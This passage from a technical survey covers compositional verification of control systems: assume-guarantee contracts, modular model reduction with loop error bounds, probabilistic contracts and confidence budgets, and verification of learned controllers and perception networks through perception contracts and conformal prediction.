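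The method in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) handles loops. It searches for contracts and controllers together in networks of discrete-time linear components. Each component's contract guarantees that its state stays in a symmetric polytope with adjustable side lengths, and any behaviour its neighbours' contracts allow is modelled as a disturbance. For each component, a linear program computes how far the state could go outside its polytope. The sum of these distances is a function $V$ of all the side lengths, and the contracts are compatible when $V = 0$.

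The linear loop from the section on contracts shows how this works. Component 1 promises $|x_1| \le r_1$ but may need $|a|r_2 + 1$, and component 2 promises $|x_2| \le r_2$ but may need $|b|r_1 + 1$. This gives

$$V(r_1, r_2) = \max(0,\ |a|r_2 + 1 - r_1) + \max(0,\ |b|r_1 + 1 - r_2).$$

For $a = b = 0.5$, $V$ is 1 at $r_1 = r_2 = 1$ and 0 at $r_1 = r_2 = 2$. For $a = b = 1.1$, the small-gain condition fails, and $V$ is at least 2 everywhere.

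$V$ is convex, so a search can start anywhere and follow its slope downhill without getting stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. An earlier method by the same group adjusted the contracts step by step and could fail if the first guess was poor. Solving each component's linear program also gives the slope of that component's distance as the promises change. Adding up these slopes gives the slope of $V$ without solving the whole problem at once. If the minimum is above zero, the method has failed to find contracts, but richer sets may still work.

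Ghasemi and colleagues tested the method on random networks of two-variable components scattered over a square field, where components less than 10 units apart influence each other. The table compares the method with solving one large linear program for the same kind of contracts and controllers. Times are in seconds, and those for the split method exclude setting up the programs.

| Variables in total | Coupling strength | One program | Split into components |
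|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 6.75 | 0.023 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 192 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 961 | 3.60 |
| 400 | 0.05 | timed out | 56.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | timed out | 26.6 |
| 20,000 | 0.00001 | timed out | 217 |

At 100 variables, splitting was more than 250 times faster. The last row is weaker evidence because Ghasemi and colleagues reduced the coupling as the networks grew, so that a solution would always exist. As a rough estimate from their description, neighbours in the 100-variable network can change an average component's state by up to about 0.5 per step, compared with 0.2 from outside disturbances. In the 20,000-variable network, neighbours can change it by about 0.01, so the largest test consists of 10,000 almost independent problems.

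### Negotiating between neighbours

Tan and colleagues also solve a small problem for each component, but requirements pass only between neighbouring components, and the equations may be nonlinear. One optimisation finds the largest inputs a component can tolerate and stay in its safe region, and a second finds the smallest region in which it is sure to stay under given inputs. If a component cannot tolerate what its neighbour might send, the method shrinks the neighbour's safe region to fit and repeats the calculation.

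In the linear loop, let $a = 2$ and $b = 0.1$, and require $|x_1| \le 5$ and $|x_2| \le 3$. Component 1 can stay within 5 only if $|x_2|$ stays within 2, so component 2's limit drops to 2. Component 2 can meet this limit as long as $|x_1|$ stays within 10, which component 1 already guarantees, so the negotiation ends with the limits 5 and 2. With $b = 0.3$, the limits keep falling until component 1 must stay within 0.56, which it cannot do because its own disturbance can push it to 1. This failure is correct, because steady disturbances drive $x_1$ to 7.5, above the required limit of 5.

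When influence between components runs in one direction, the procedure starts with the components that influence no others and works backwards. Tan and colleagues prove that it then stops after finitely many steps and finds compatible contracts whenever contracts of the chosen form exist. They prove a similar result for networks of identical components, where one component's calculation applies to all of them. For general networks, any contracts the procedure finds are valid, but it may miss some that exist. If it finds none, they suggest merging several components and trying again.

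Splitting saves effort here because it shrinks a matrix that the tool has to find. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, the tool tries to write it as a sum of squares, which requires a matrix with one row for each product of variables up to half the polynomial's degree. In the example of cars driving in a row, each car has two variables and also reads the speed of the car ahead. With a quadratic barrier function, the condition for one car has three variables and degree 4, so the matrix has 10 rows. For ten cars at once, the condition has 20 variables and the matrix has 231 rows.

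### Does an automated split beat verifying the whole?

In the benchmarks so far, people tested their own methods on systems that suited those methods. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) ran a more neutral test in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*. They took a set of concurrent systems and tried every way of dividing each one into two parts, using learned assumptions and two verification tools. They then added more copies of repeated tasks to see whether the divided proof could handle larger systems than a proof of the whole.

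Splitting rarely saved effort. Assume-guarantee reasoning verified larger systems than the ordinary method in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The researchers tried every two-part division, so a poor choice of where to cut the systems cannot explain the result. Three or more parts, or assumptions written by a person, might still have worked better. The systems were finite-state programs, so the result does not carry over directly to hybrid systems, where the computation needed for continuous variables grows differently.

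Where a system is split can matter more than how finely, as an experiment by Kanno and colleagues illustrates. They compute control plans for twelve agents in a ring. Each agent has a pump, an upper tank and a lower tank, and its pump also feeds the next agent's upper tank. The plans must keep the water levels within limits for 300 seconds, and the limits are strict for some agents and loose for others. The margin in the table is the worst agent's distance from violating its requirements, so a negative margin means that no valid plan was found for at least one group of agents. The time is for the slowest group.

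| Grouping | Margin | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 single agents | −2.18 | 0.34 |
| 3 groups of 4 | −1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 groups of 6 | +1.24 | 27.28 |
| All 12 together | +2.83 | 161.89 |
| Groups of 4, 2, 3 and 3, chosen by hand | +0.82 | 5.44 |

Most of the single agents fail because a neighbour's pump affects an agent's upper tank about 1.6 times as strongly as its own pump. The two groupings with at most four agents per group take about the same time, but only the one Kanno and colleagues chose by hand succeeds. They placed its boundaries so that every agent exposed to a pump in another group has loose limits. Checking its four groups one after another on one computer would take at most 22 seconds, compared with 162 for the whole ring.

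Assuming a tighter limit on one pump also helped. Agent 12's pump can run at up to 1.5 volts from its normal setting, but agent 12's own specification limits it to 1 volt. Agent 1 fails alone when it plans for 1.5 volts but succeeds when it assumes 1 volt. Kanno and colleagues prove that if only one agent relies on such an assumption, no grouping can create a circular argument, so engineers can regroup the agents without checking the logic again. The reported times are for finding a controller, so they do not directly predict how long it would take to verify an existing one.

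### When a split is likely to pay

How much time splitting can save depends on how fast the computation time for the undivided problem grows with its size. In the experiment of Ghasemi and colleagues, the time for one large program grew roughly with the cube of the number of variables between 20 and 100. With cubic growth, dividing a system into ten equal parts makes one round of calculations about a hundred times faster, so the search for contracts can take many rounds and still save time. Reachability tools for linear systems scale better. In the 2026 competition, CORA's time for the clamped beam grew only with about the 1.6th power of the number of variables between 200 and 1,000. Ten parts would then make each round about four times faster, and a search that needed more than about four rounds would take longer than solving the undivided problem. Splitting can therefore save the most time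 where the undivided problem's computation time grows steeply, as it does with joint modes, nonlinear equations and combinations of controller choices.

Each part's local problem also has to include the signals the part receives from its neighbours. A car with two variables of its own that reads one number from the car ahead has a local problem with three variables. If a part reads every variable of its neighbours, its local problem may be almost as large as the original. Having few signals does not guarantee a small problem, because even one signal may carry a long history, like the stream of digits that required a million-state assumption.

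Strong coupling makes the proof less precise rather than slower. In the linear loop, the ranges that the contracts have to allow widen quickly as the coupling grows. If they become wider than the specification permits, the components have to be merged or their contracts have to describe more than ranges.

Repeated parts save work when one contract fits every copy, as in the networks of identical components that Tan and colleagues treat. Reusing proofs after a design change also saves work, as in the train example. But repetition alone is not enough. In tests by Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke, the systems grew by adding copies of the same task, and divided proofs still seldom handled much larger systems than undivided ones.

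## Can each component be reduced separately before the parts are joined?

Contracts don't simplify each component's equations, so a component with a thousand variables still takes a lot of computation to verify. Reducing each component first would shrink these local problems, but the reduced components' errors would then affect one another through the interface. Whether the errors stay small depends on how strongly the components amplify each other's signals.

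### A reduced component as a contract

Suppose an engineer has proved that the outputs of a component and its reduced model differ by at most $\varepsilon$ whenever the input stays within a range $R$. This is a contract in which the input range is the assumption and the error bound is the guarantee.

In a feedback loop, the bound alone is not enough, because each reduced component receives its input from another reduced component and that input is slightly wrong. We therefore also need the peak gain $\gamma$ of the full component, the most by which its output can change when its input changes by one unit. Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the full components, $\hat G_1$ and $\hat G_2$ for the reduced ones, and $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ for their outputs, with each component's output feeding the other. Then

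$$|y_1 - \hat y_1| \;\le\; |G_1(y_2) - G_1(\hat y_2)| + |G_1(\hat y_2) - \hat G_1(\hat y_2)| \;\le\; \gamma_1 e_2 + \varepsilon_1,$$

where $e_i$ is the largest output error of component $i$ so far. The same argument gives $e_2 \le \gamma_2 e_1 + \varepsilon_2$. If $\gamma_1\gamma_2 < 1$, substituting one inequality into the other yields

$$e_1 \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_1 + \gamma_1\varepsilon_2}{1 - \gamma_1\gamma_2}.$$

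If both local errors are 0.1, gains of 0.5 give a bound of 0.2, and gains of 0.9 give a bound of 1.0. The local errors apply only if $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ stay within the assumed ranges. Both signals belong to the reduced loop, so a tool can check this assumption without analyzing the full components.

Strong coupling also increases the error by making the signals larger, since $\varepsilon$ for a linear component is proportional to the size of its input. Suppose each reduced component is accurate to 1% of its input, and an outside disturbance adds up to 1 to each output. With gains of 0.5, the signals stay near 2, the local errors near 0.02 and the total error near 0.04. With gains of 0.9, the signals can reach 11 and the total error 1.1.

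### What a component loses when it is reduced alone

Balanced truncation of a single component treats every input as equally likely and every output as equally important. Consider a component with two variables, both of which its neighbour can read:

$$a' = -a + d, \qquad b' = -b + 0.1\,w.$$

The disturbance $d$ comes from outside the system, and $w$ comes from the neighbouring component. When the component is considered in isolation, the Hankel singular values are 0.5 for $a$ and 0.05 for $b$, so a one-variable reduced model keeps $a$ and drops $b$. The error is at most a tenth of $w$.

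Suppose the neighbour responds with $w = 9(a + b)$. The second equation becomes $b' = -0.1\,b + 0.9\,a$. If $d$ stays at 1, then $a$ settles at 1 and $b$ at 9, whereas the reduced model keeps $b = 0$. The loop formula gives exactly this error, because $\gamma_1\gamma_2 = 0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$, the local error is also $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$, and $0.9/(1 - 0.9) = 9$. If the neighbour responds with $w = 11(a + b)$, then $b$ grows without limit while the reduced loop settles. The product of the gains is then 1.1, so the formula gives no bound.

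This also happens in realistic models. In *Modular Model Order Reduction for Inverter-Based Power Systems*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used vector fitting, a standard technique, to fit simplified models to two areas of a power grid separately. Both models were stable, but the grid model became unstable when they were connected.

### Reducing with the whole system in view

One remedy is to measure each variable's importance in the connected system. *SiMpLIfy* (2014), a software toolbox, does this by computing the two Gramians of the whole system and keeping only the diagonal block that belongs to each component. Balancing the whole system would mix variables from different components and lose the interface between them. In the example above, the entries for $b$ in the component's own Gramians are 0.005 and 0.5. In the connected system's Gramians, they are about 3.7 and 5, larger than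 the 0.5 and 4.2 for $a$, so $b$ no longer looks negligible.

The diagonal blocks of the whole system's Gramians generally do not satisfy its Lyapunov equations, so the classical error bound does not follow. *Model reduction of interconnected linear systems* (Sandberg and Murray, 2008) uses matrix inequalities to extend balanced truncation in two ways that preserve the interconnection. Inequalities help because they can have block-diagonal solutions when the equations do not. If block-diagonal Gramians satisfy the Lyapunov inequalities of the whole system, balancing never mixes components, and the bound of twice the sum of the discarded values holds for the same reason as with shared Gramians in a switched system. Such Gramians can exist even when the small-gain condition fails. For example, in the linear loop with couplings 1.1 and −1.1, half the identity matrix serves as both Gramians.

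The drawback of this approach is that it requires solving one large problem for the whole system. The power grid of Zhang and colleagues has 1,305 variables in three areas, so each block-diagonal Gramian has about 477,000 unknown entries. In the earlier experiments, the matrix-inequality method ran out of time with about 39,000 unknowns.

Another way to protect the interface is to keep it unchanged during reduction. In *Interface-Preserving H∞ Model Reduction of Network Systems*, Leiter and Zelazo (2026) require the reduced model to keep every variable that an input drives or an output measures. They prove that the smallest possible size of the reduced model is then the number of independent input and output directions, and that everything beyond those directions can be chosen freely.

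A reduced model can be much more accurate if it can combine variables instead of only keeping or dropping each one. One example models three rooms in a row, with the heater and thermometer both in the first. Keeping only the first and third rooms gives a worst-case error of 0.5, half the response of the full system, because the third room is connected to the first only through the missing second. Keeping the first room and the best weighted combination of the other two lowers the error to about 0.03.

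They also tested the idea on a thermal model of a computer chip with 65,566 variables and 30 functional units that had to stay identifiable. Their method groups the chip's interior points into larger blocks. At every size, it was more accurate than Kron reduction, the usual alternative, which eliminates the interior by assuming it settles instantly. Balanced truncation was more accurate still, but its variables no longer correspond to places on the chip. Preserving the interface therefore makes the reduced model either less accurate or larger, which is worthwhile if other teams must connect their own models to it.

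### Giving each component an error budget

The loop formula can also be used to set an error budget for each component. If the first output may be wrong by at most 0.2 and both gains are 0.9, each component may have a local error of up to 0.02. With gains of 0.5, the limit is 0.1. An engineer can also give a larger share to the component that is harder to reduce, as long as $\varepsilon_1 + \gamma_1\varepsilon_2$ does not increase. Each team can then reduce its component separately, by any method that meets its budget.

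Janssen, Besselink and colleagues (2023) developed this top-down approach in *Modular Model Reduction of Interconnected Systems*, using tools from robust control. They treat each reduced component as the full component plus an unknown error of limited size, and check whether any combination of errors within those limits could make the whole system violate its requirement. Poort, Janssen and colleagues (2024) work on the same kind of modular reduction for lithography machines, which print the patterns on computer chips.

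Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to the power grid. They left a 34-variable study area unreduced and cut the two areas around it from 367 variables to 61 and from 904 to 48, which shrank the whole model from 1,305 variables to 143. The requirement allowed the grid's response to deviate by a quarter of its magnitude plus 0.01 at each frequency. They solved a matrix inequality at each of 1,000 frequencies to convert this requirement into error limits for the two outer areas. If both reductions stay within their limits at every frequency, the theorem guarantees the overall accuracy and the stability of the connected grid.

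One of the three reduction methods compared, the greedy Loewner method, needs only measured frequency responses, so it is useful when a manufacturer keeps a device's equations secret. It improves the fit wherever the error is largest until the error is within budget.

| Method | Variables kept in the two areas | Time to reduce (s) | Share of local budgets used | Share of overall budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
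| Balanced truncation | 73 and 62 | 31 and 295 | 70% and 93% | 4.3% |
| Balanced truncation weighted by the budgets | 61 and 44 | 32 and 257 | 81% and 88% | 2.1% |
| Greedy Loewner | 82 and 48 | 23 and 11 | 48% and 56% | 7.4% |

The last two columns show that the budgets are conservative. The local reductions used up to 93% of their allowed error, but the connected grid used at most 7.4% of its own. The budgets must cover the worst combination of errors, and the actual errors were far below that worst case. The reduced areas could probably have been smaller.

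The result is not enough for a safety proof. Zhang and colleagues checked the inequality only at the 1,000 sampled frequencies, so they could have missed a narrow peak between two of them. The theorem also bounds the error's energy, not its maximum. The inequality from the section on balanced truncation can convert the energy bound into a bound on the maximum, but this multiplies it by twice the total number of variables in the two models. For plain balanced truncation, the measured error of 0.0061 then gives a bound of about 18, which is useless, so a proof would have to integrate the error's impulse response instead.

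The third gap is linearisation, which the error budgets do not cover. Simulating one second of the nonlinear grid took 112 seconds. Replacing the two outer areas with linear models cut this to 13.2 seconds, and reducing those linear models cut it to 8.6, so most of the saving came from linearisation. In simulation, though, when one inverter shut down for a hundredth of a second, the voltage in the reduced model stayed within 0.21% of the voltage in the nonlinear one.

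### Components that switch

The loop formula does not work for a component that switches, because the component's gain is infinite. Near the thermostat's guard at 21 degrees, an input error of 0.02 degrees can change the heating rate by 2 degrees an hour.

The guard-widening remedy from the section on switching still works if we leave the controller unreduced and reduce only the continuous components. For every run of the full system, the reduced system then has a run in which the heater switches at the same moments, so the controller passes on no error. The formula applies to the continuous components alone, provided that $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ hold across every change of mode.

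*Interconnection-based Model Reduction for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) reduces a switching component to suit the neighbour it will be connected to. It models the neighbour as a generator that produces the component's input, or as a filter that processes its output. The reduced model is also a linear hybrid system and follows the same schedule of flows and jumps as the full one. It has as many variables as the generator or filter, so a more complicated neighbour leads to a larger reduced model. The method matches the component's responses for that generator or filter, so a safety proof would need a separate bound for any other signals the neighbour might send.

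### Steering the full component towards the reduced one

So far, the inputs of a component were disturbances or signals from neighbours. If the component also has a control input, a controller can use it to hold the full component close to the reduced one. Rungger and Zamani (2015), in *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems*, express this with a simulation function $V(\hat x, x)$ of the reduced and full states. In its linear form it satisfies

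$$|y - \hat y| \le V, \qquad V' \;\le\; -\lambda V + \rho\,|\hat u| + \mu\,|w - \hat w|.$$

The first condition makes $V$ an upper bound on the output error. The second requires that, for every control $\hat u$ of the reduced model, the full component has a control $u$ with which $V$ decays at rate $\lambda$, apart from a term for $\hat u$ and a term for the mismatch between the neighbours' signals $w$ and $\hat w$. The bisimulation functions of Girard and Pappas serve a similar purpose but have no mismatch term. Integrating the second condition gives a gain of $\gamma = \mu/\lambda$ and, once the effect of the starting states has died away, a local error of $\varepsilon = \rho \max|\hat u|/\lambda$. Under a small-gain condition, the errors of several components then combine as in the loop formula. These are peak errors, so a safety proof can use them.

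Control can also lower the gain. Suppose a full component $x' = -x + 0.9\,w + u$ has a reduced model with the same equation, and its control is $u = \hat u - 8(x - \hat x)$. The difference between the two states decays nine times as fast as it would without the feedback term, and the gain falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Two such components in a loop multiply a local error by about 1.1 instead of 10.

For linear components, Rungger and Zamani characterise exactly when such a function exists. One of their conditions, which resembles Leiter and Zelazo's rule, is that any direct effect of the neighbours' signals must either lie in directions that the reduced model keeps or be one that the control can cancel. In an example with four linear components, they used the abstraction to design a controller for a temporal-logic requirement (a rule about the order and timing of events), and they report that the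 design would not have been possible without it. *Compositional Synthesis of Finite Abstractions for Networks of Systems* (2018) extends the approach to discrete time, using finite abstractions of the components and again a small-gain condition.

The method does not transfer to pure verification, where nobody may choose the inputs. If $u$ is a disturbance, it drives the full component's state.

### A planner that uses a reduced model

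Layered control puts the same idea to practical use. A planner computes commands from a small, slow model, and a fast tracking controller makes the physical system follow them. Takayama, Iovine and colleagues (2026), in *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, write a contract for each layer and connect the contracts in both directions:

- The planner guarantees that consecutive commands differ by at most a fixed amount, and the tracking layer assumes this.
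- The tracking layer guarantees that the system is close to the command by the end of each planning interval. This implies the planner's assumption that its model mispredicts the next state by at most $\varepsilon_E$.

Each planning interval must be long enough for the tracking layer to settle. The command stays fixed during each interval, so each layer relies only on the other's past behavior, and the proof is by induction over intervals. For safety, a "governor" between the layers slows or freezes the command when the system comes too close to its limits. The tracking layer can then keep the system safe whatever command the planner sends, so the planner matters only for reaching the goal.

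The example is a battery and a supercapacitor (a device that stores little energy but delivers it quickly) on a shared electrical line. The full model has five variables, while the planner's model has only the two charges and assumes the voltage is constant. The proved settling time is 0.43 seconds, shorter than the planning interval of 0.5 seconds. In simulation, the system settled in 0.23 seconds, the voltage stayed between 400.0 and 400.3 volts against limits of 380 and 420, and the battery reached its target charge after about 3.8 seconds.

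In each interval, the reduced model mispredicts the battery's charge by about 0.06 ampere-seconds and the supercapacitor's by about 1.75. The supercapacitor's error is larger because it absorbs all the fast disturbances that the planner ignores. The planner plans 20 steps ahead, and the safety margin has to grow with every step, reaching 1.2 ampere-seconds for the battery. By the same rule, the supercapacitor would need a margin of about 33, so Takayama and colleagues treat its charge limits as soft and do not guarantee them.

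The layers are also less separate in the example than in the theory. The governor filters the voltage command, but the battery's current follows the planner's command directly. The safety requirement includes a limit on this current, which is met only because the planner's constraints keep its commands within that limit. Passing the command for battery current through the governor as well would make safety independent of the planner again.

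## What remains of the guarantees when components are random or learned?

The guarantees so far hold for every behaviour that a component's equations allow. Some components cannot meet such guarantees. A relay may stick once in ten thousand runs, and a neural network that reads camera images has no equations from which to derive a limit on its error. Hampus and Nyberg, who extend contract theory to such cases, also list communication delays, rounding errors and human behaviour. Engineers can often show only that a guarantee for these components holds with a certain probability, and a proof built from separate proofs about each component has to combine the probabilities.

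### Contracts with probabilities

*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) adds to an ordinary contract a list of the input signals that count as random and a probability distribution over their histories. A component satisfies the contract with level $\beta$ if, with probability at least $\beta$, the random inputs are such that the guarantee holds whatever the other inputs do. Suppose the pump of the boiler from the earlier example fails in one heating season out of 10,000. The boiler has level 0.9999 if, while the pump works, it keeps its guarantee at every voltage its contract allows. The contract assigns no probabilities to the voltage, so the level holds even for the worst voltage record it allows.

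When two such components run together, their levels multiply. The theorem requires the two contracts to have different random inputs that are independent of each other and that neither component controls. Levels also multiply under refinement. In one example, the designers assume that a certain fault never happens and later learn that it can. They keep both components and multiply the old level by the probability that the system is still safe given that the old contract holds.

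Delahaye and Caillaud rejected contracts about the share of time a component meets its guarantee. Two components that each work half of the time may never work at the same moment, so multiplying their shares can overestimate how often both work. *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) does treat such availability requirements. Subtracting both components' failure shares from 100% gives a safe lower bound, so two components that each work 90% of the time both work at least 80% of the time.

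In *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017), Li, Nuzzo and colleagues put the probability inside the assumption and the guarantee. They write both in a version of signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on signals over time. The basic statements in this version have the form "this inequality holds now with probability at least $p$". A contract is then either satisfied or not, so the ordinary algebra of contracts still applies. For linear systems with random disturbances, they turn the checks into optimisation problems, using conservative approximations that keep the answers sound.

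A formula that bounds the probability of meeting a requirement at each time can allow a much lower probability of meeting it throughout. Suppose a room must be comfortable with probability 0.8 at each hour of the day. If the hours were independent, a room that just met this requirement would stay comfortable all day with probability $0.8^{24}$, or about 0.5%.

### Adding up the failures

Let $p_i$ be the probability that component $i$ breaks its contract. If no component does, the deterministic proof from the earlier sections applies and the system is safe. Therefore

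$$\Pr(\text{system unsafe}) \;\le\; p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n.$$

If each of one hundred components fails with probability at most 0.0001, the whole system fails with probability at most 0.01. This union bound holds even when the failures depend on one another. Multiplying the components' success probabilities lowers the bound on system failure only slightly, to 0.00995, and requires the failures to be independent.

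Components that can fail from a common cause are not independent. If one power cut can stop both the boiler and the radiator's valve, the power supply is a random input of both contracts, and Delahaye and Caillaud's theorem does not apply. An engineer could give each contract its own copy of the power supply and multiply the probabilities anyway, but the result would describe a different system, one with two independent power supplies.

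Wrongly assuming independence is most dangerous where one component backs up another. Suppose an alarm fails only if two thermometers both fail, and each fails once in a thousand runs. If their failures were independent, the alarm would fail once in a million runs. If a shared power supply causes all the failures, the thermometers fail together and the alarm fails once in a thousand runs.

The individual probabilities must also refer to the same period and to the assembled system. If 0.0001 is each component's failure probability per hour, the bound for a hundred components reaches 1 after a hundred hours. A component's failure probability may change when it is connected to a different neighbour from the one it was tested with.

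### Confidence is a second budget

A failure probability estimated from tests is uncertain, because the test runs may by chance have included unusually few failures. Test results therefore come with a confidence level, such as "the failure probability is at most 0.0001, with 99% confidence". The 99% describes the testing procedure, which has at most a 1% chance of producing a false bound.

The chances of a false certificate add up too. With one hundred certificates at 99% confidence, the union bound on the chance that at least one is false is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, so the bound gives no guarantee that all of them are true. Even with independent tests, the chance that all are true may be as low as $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. To get 95% confidence overall from the union bound, each certificate needs 99.95% confidence, since $0.05/100 = 0.0005$.

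The higher confidence is cheap, but the low failure probability is not. If a component passes $n$ independent test runs without a failure, its failure probability is at most $p$ with confidence $1 - \delta$, provided that $(1-p)^n \le \delta$. This gives:

| What the tests have to show | Confidence | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One component fails at most once in 10,000 runs | 99% | about 46,000 |
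| The same | 99.95% | about 76,000 |
| Each of 100 components does so | 95% for all together | about 7.6 million |
| The whole system fails at most once in 100 runs | 95% | 299 |

The last two rows support the same conclusion about the system, but testing the components separately takes about 25,000 times as many runs. Component tests may be shorter, and engineers can reuse them after a design change, but those savings would have to be enormous to make up for the extra runs.

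Splitting makes more sense when most components have proofs. If only two of the hundred need tests, each can have half of both budgets and needs 736 failure-free runs. *ScenicProver* (2025) presents a tool that combines proofs and tests in this way. On two example systems, under stated assumptions, the tool reached a stronger result than testing alone with the same number of tests.

### Neural networks as controllers

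*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies the basic assume-guarantee rule to a system whose neural network component must satisfy the assumption $A$.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) obtains $A$ from a proof in the logic that KeYmaera X uses. If the earlier robot is forbidden to reverse, it may drive at speed $d$ only if the measured distance to the obstacle exceeds $(d + 1.5) \times 0.2$ metres. When a neural network chooses $d$, a network verifier searches for a distance at which the network's choice breaks this condition, for example a speed above 3 metres per second at 0.9 metres. If a sound verifier shows that no such distance exists, the robot is safe for any number of control cycles. The search involves no differential equations, and the result is as strong as the proofs in the earlier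 sections.

This works when the network's inputs are a few physical quantities, but not when they are images, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a runway in fog.

### Assumptions about perception

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the camera and the network out of the analysis. They model the controller and the vehicle as a finite-state system and check that it is safe with perfect perception. Then they compute the weakest assumption about the network's estimates, which is the set of all estimate sequences that keep the vehicle safe. They consider it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies this assumption, so they use it as a run-time monitor.

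Their case study is an airplane that steers itself along a taxiway. Suppose the plane can be left of centre, in the centre or right of centre, and moves one position to the right whenever the network reports "left". If it starts in the centre, it leaves the taxiway after two reports of "left" without a "right" between them, so the monitor has to block the second one. The monitor receives only the network's estimates, so it cannot detect a gust that pushes the plane one position to the right. If such a gust may have occurred, even the first "left" could take the plane off the taxiway, and the monitor has to block it although the report may be correct. The plane also needs a safe action, such as braking, for when it has no estimate. To find out how restrictive a monitor would be in practice, Păsăreanu and colleagues measure the network's error rates and calculate how often its estimates would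 violate the assumption.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives each assumption a monitor that outputs a confidence instead of a yes or no, and combines these confidences into one confidence that the safety guarantee applies. In two case studies, the combined confidence matched the observed frequencies better than the individual monitors' confidences did.

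Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois describes the network's error directly. A perception contract $M$ assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of possible estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

1. Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the network's estimate lies in $M(x)$.
2. Correctness: the system is safe if the controller receives any estimate from $M(x)$.

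Correctness is an ordinary reachability problem with a bounded disturbance. Conformance has to come from data.

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this on a simulated aircraft that finds the runway with a camera. The aircraft model has six variables, and the approach starts 2.3 kilometres out. From 40,000 sampled images, they fitted a ball of possible estimates around each state. If the computed reachable set left the approach corridor, the algorithm split the set of initial states, removed the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and fitted the contract again. After 12 rounds, the reachable set stayed inside the corridor, and 92.4% of the sampled estimates lay inside their balls.

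All 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 under the removed conditions were unsafe. Some of the removed conditions had normal daylight, but glare hid the runway markings. The contract is therefore a good guide to where the system works. In a second experiment, a drone with 12 variables flew through gates. It was safe in all 20 runs inside the computed conditions and unsafe in 19 of 20 outside them.

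The contract gives a much weaker safety guarantee than the reachability proof suggests, because the proof requires every estimate to lie in its ball. The 30 landings produced about 1,000 estimates each, and 98.6% of these conformed. If the misses were independent, fewer than one landing in a million would have none. Yet 29 of the 30 landings stayed inside the computed reachable set, so most misses were harmless, but the proof doesn't explain why. All 30 landings were safe, but this alone shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 10% of landings fail.

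Li and colleagues compute their conformance figure with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the gap between a measured and a true frequency only if the contract is fixed before sampling. They fitted the contract to the same samples they used to measure conformance, so a strict bound would need new samples.

A perception contract starts from the true state, which a running system does not know. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) invert the contract in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. For each estimate, a second network samples the states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of them were true. They tested this in simulated driving with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real networks. The correction made 33 of the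 other 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average.

In the remaining 12 cases, the sampled set sometimes missed the true state, and on separate test data it contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The theorem behind the method also relies on the strong condition that any action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. The paper's example measures risk as distance from the centre of the lane, which does not satisfy this condition. A car near the left edge has to steer right, but the same steering could push a car on the right side over the right edge, even if that car is slightly closer to the centre. The argument can work only if the possible states all lie on the same side of the lane.

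### Error bounds measured from data

Learned reduced models have a similar problem. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) contrasts the error bounds of classical reduction, which follow from the equations, with learned models, which researchers judge by their average accuracy. Conformal prediction is a common way to get a bound from data:

1. Run the learned model on $K$ trajectories that were not used for training, and record the largest error on each.
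2. Sort these errors, and let $C$ be the one at position $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$.
3. The error on a new trajectory is at most $C$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

With 99 trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$, $C$ is the 95th smallest error. The method works without knowing the system's equations or the model's internals. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) bounds the gap between a learned model and the true system in this way, then uses the bound to design controllers that keep the true system safe for a limited period with high probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the method to the margin by which a predicted trajectory meets its specification.

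The probability in step 3 already accounts for the randomness of the calibration sample, so these bounds need no separate confidence level, and their failure probabilities add across components. But if each of a hundred components has $\delta = 0.0001$, each needs at least 9,999 calibration trajectories, because with fewer the position in step 2 exceeds $K$.

The guarantee holds on average over all trajectories, not for each one. Suppose a learned model of the thousand-room building is wrong by at most 0.1 degrees on ordinary days and by 2 degrees on stormy ones. If 4 of the 99 calibration days were stormy, $C$ is at most 0.1, and the bound fails on every stormy day. A similar problem can occur in space. *Conformal risk control for model-form uncertainty in parametric non-intrusive reduced-order models* (2026) found that, for a pattern that travels along a line, its uncertainty estimate had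 the right overall size but did not show where along the pattern the error was.

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the samples are reordered. The new trajectory must therefore come from the same source as the calibration data. In a stormy month it does not, so the 95% guarantee no longer applies. If the new distribution gives every event a probability within $\eta$ of the old one, the failure probability is at most $\delta + \eta$. If each of a hundred components shifts by 0.01, the $\eta$ terms alone add up to 1, and the summed bound guarantees nothing.

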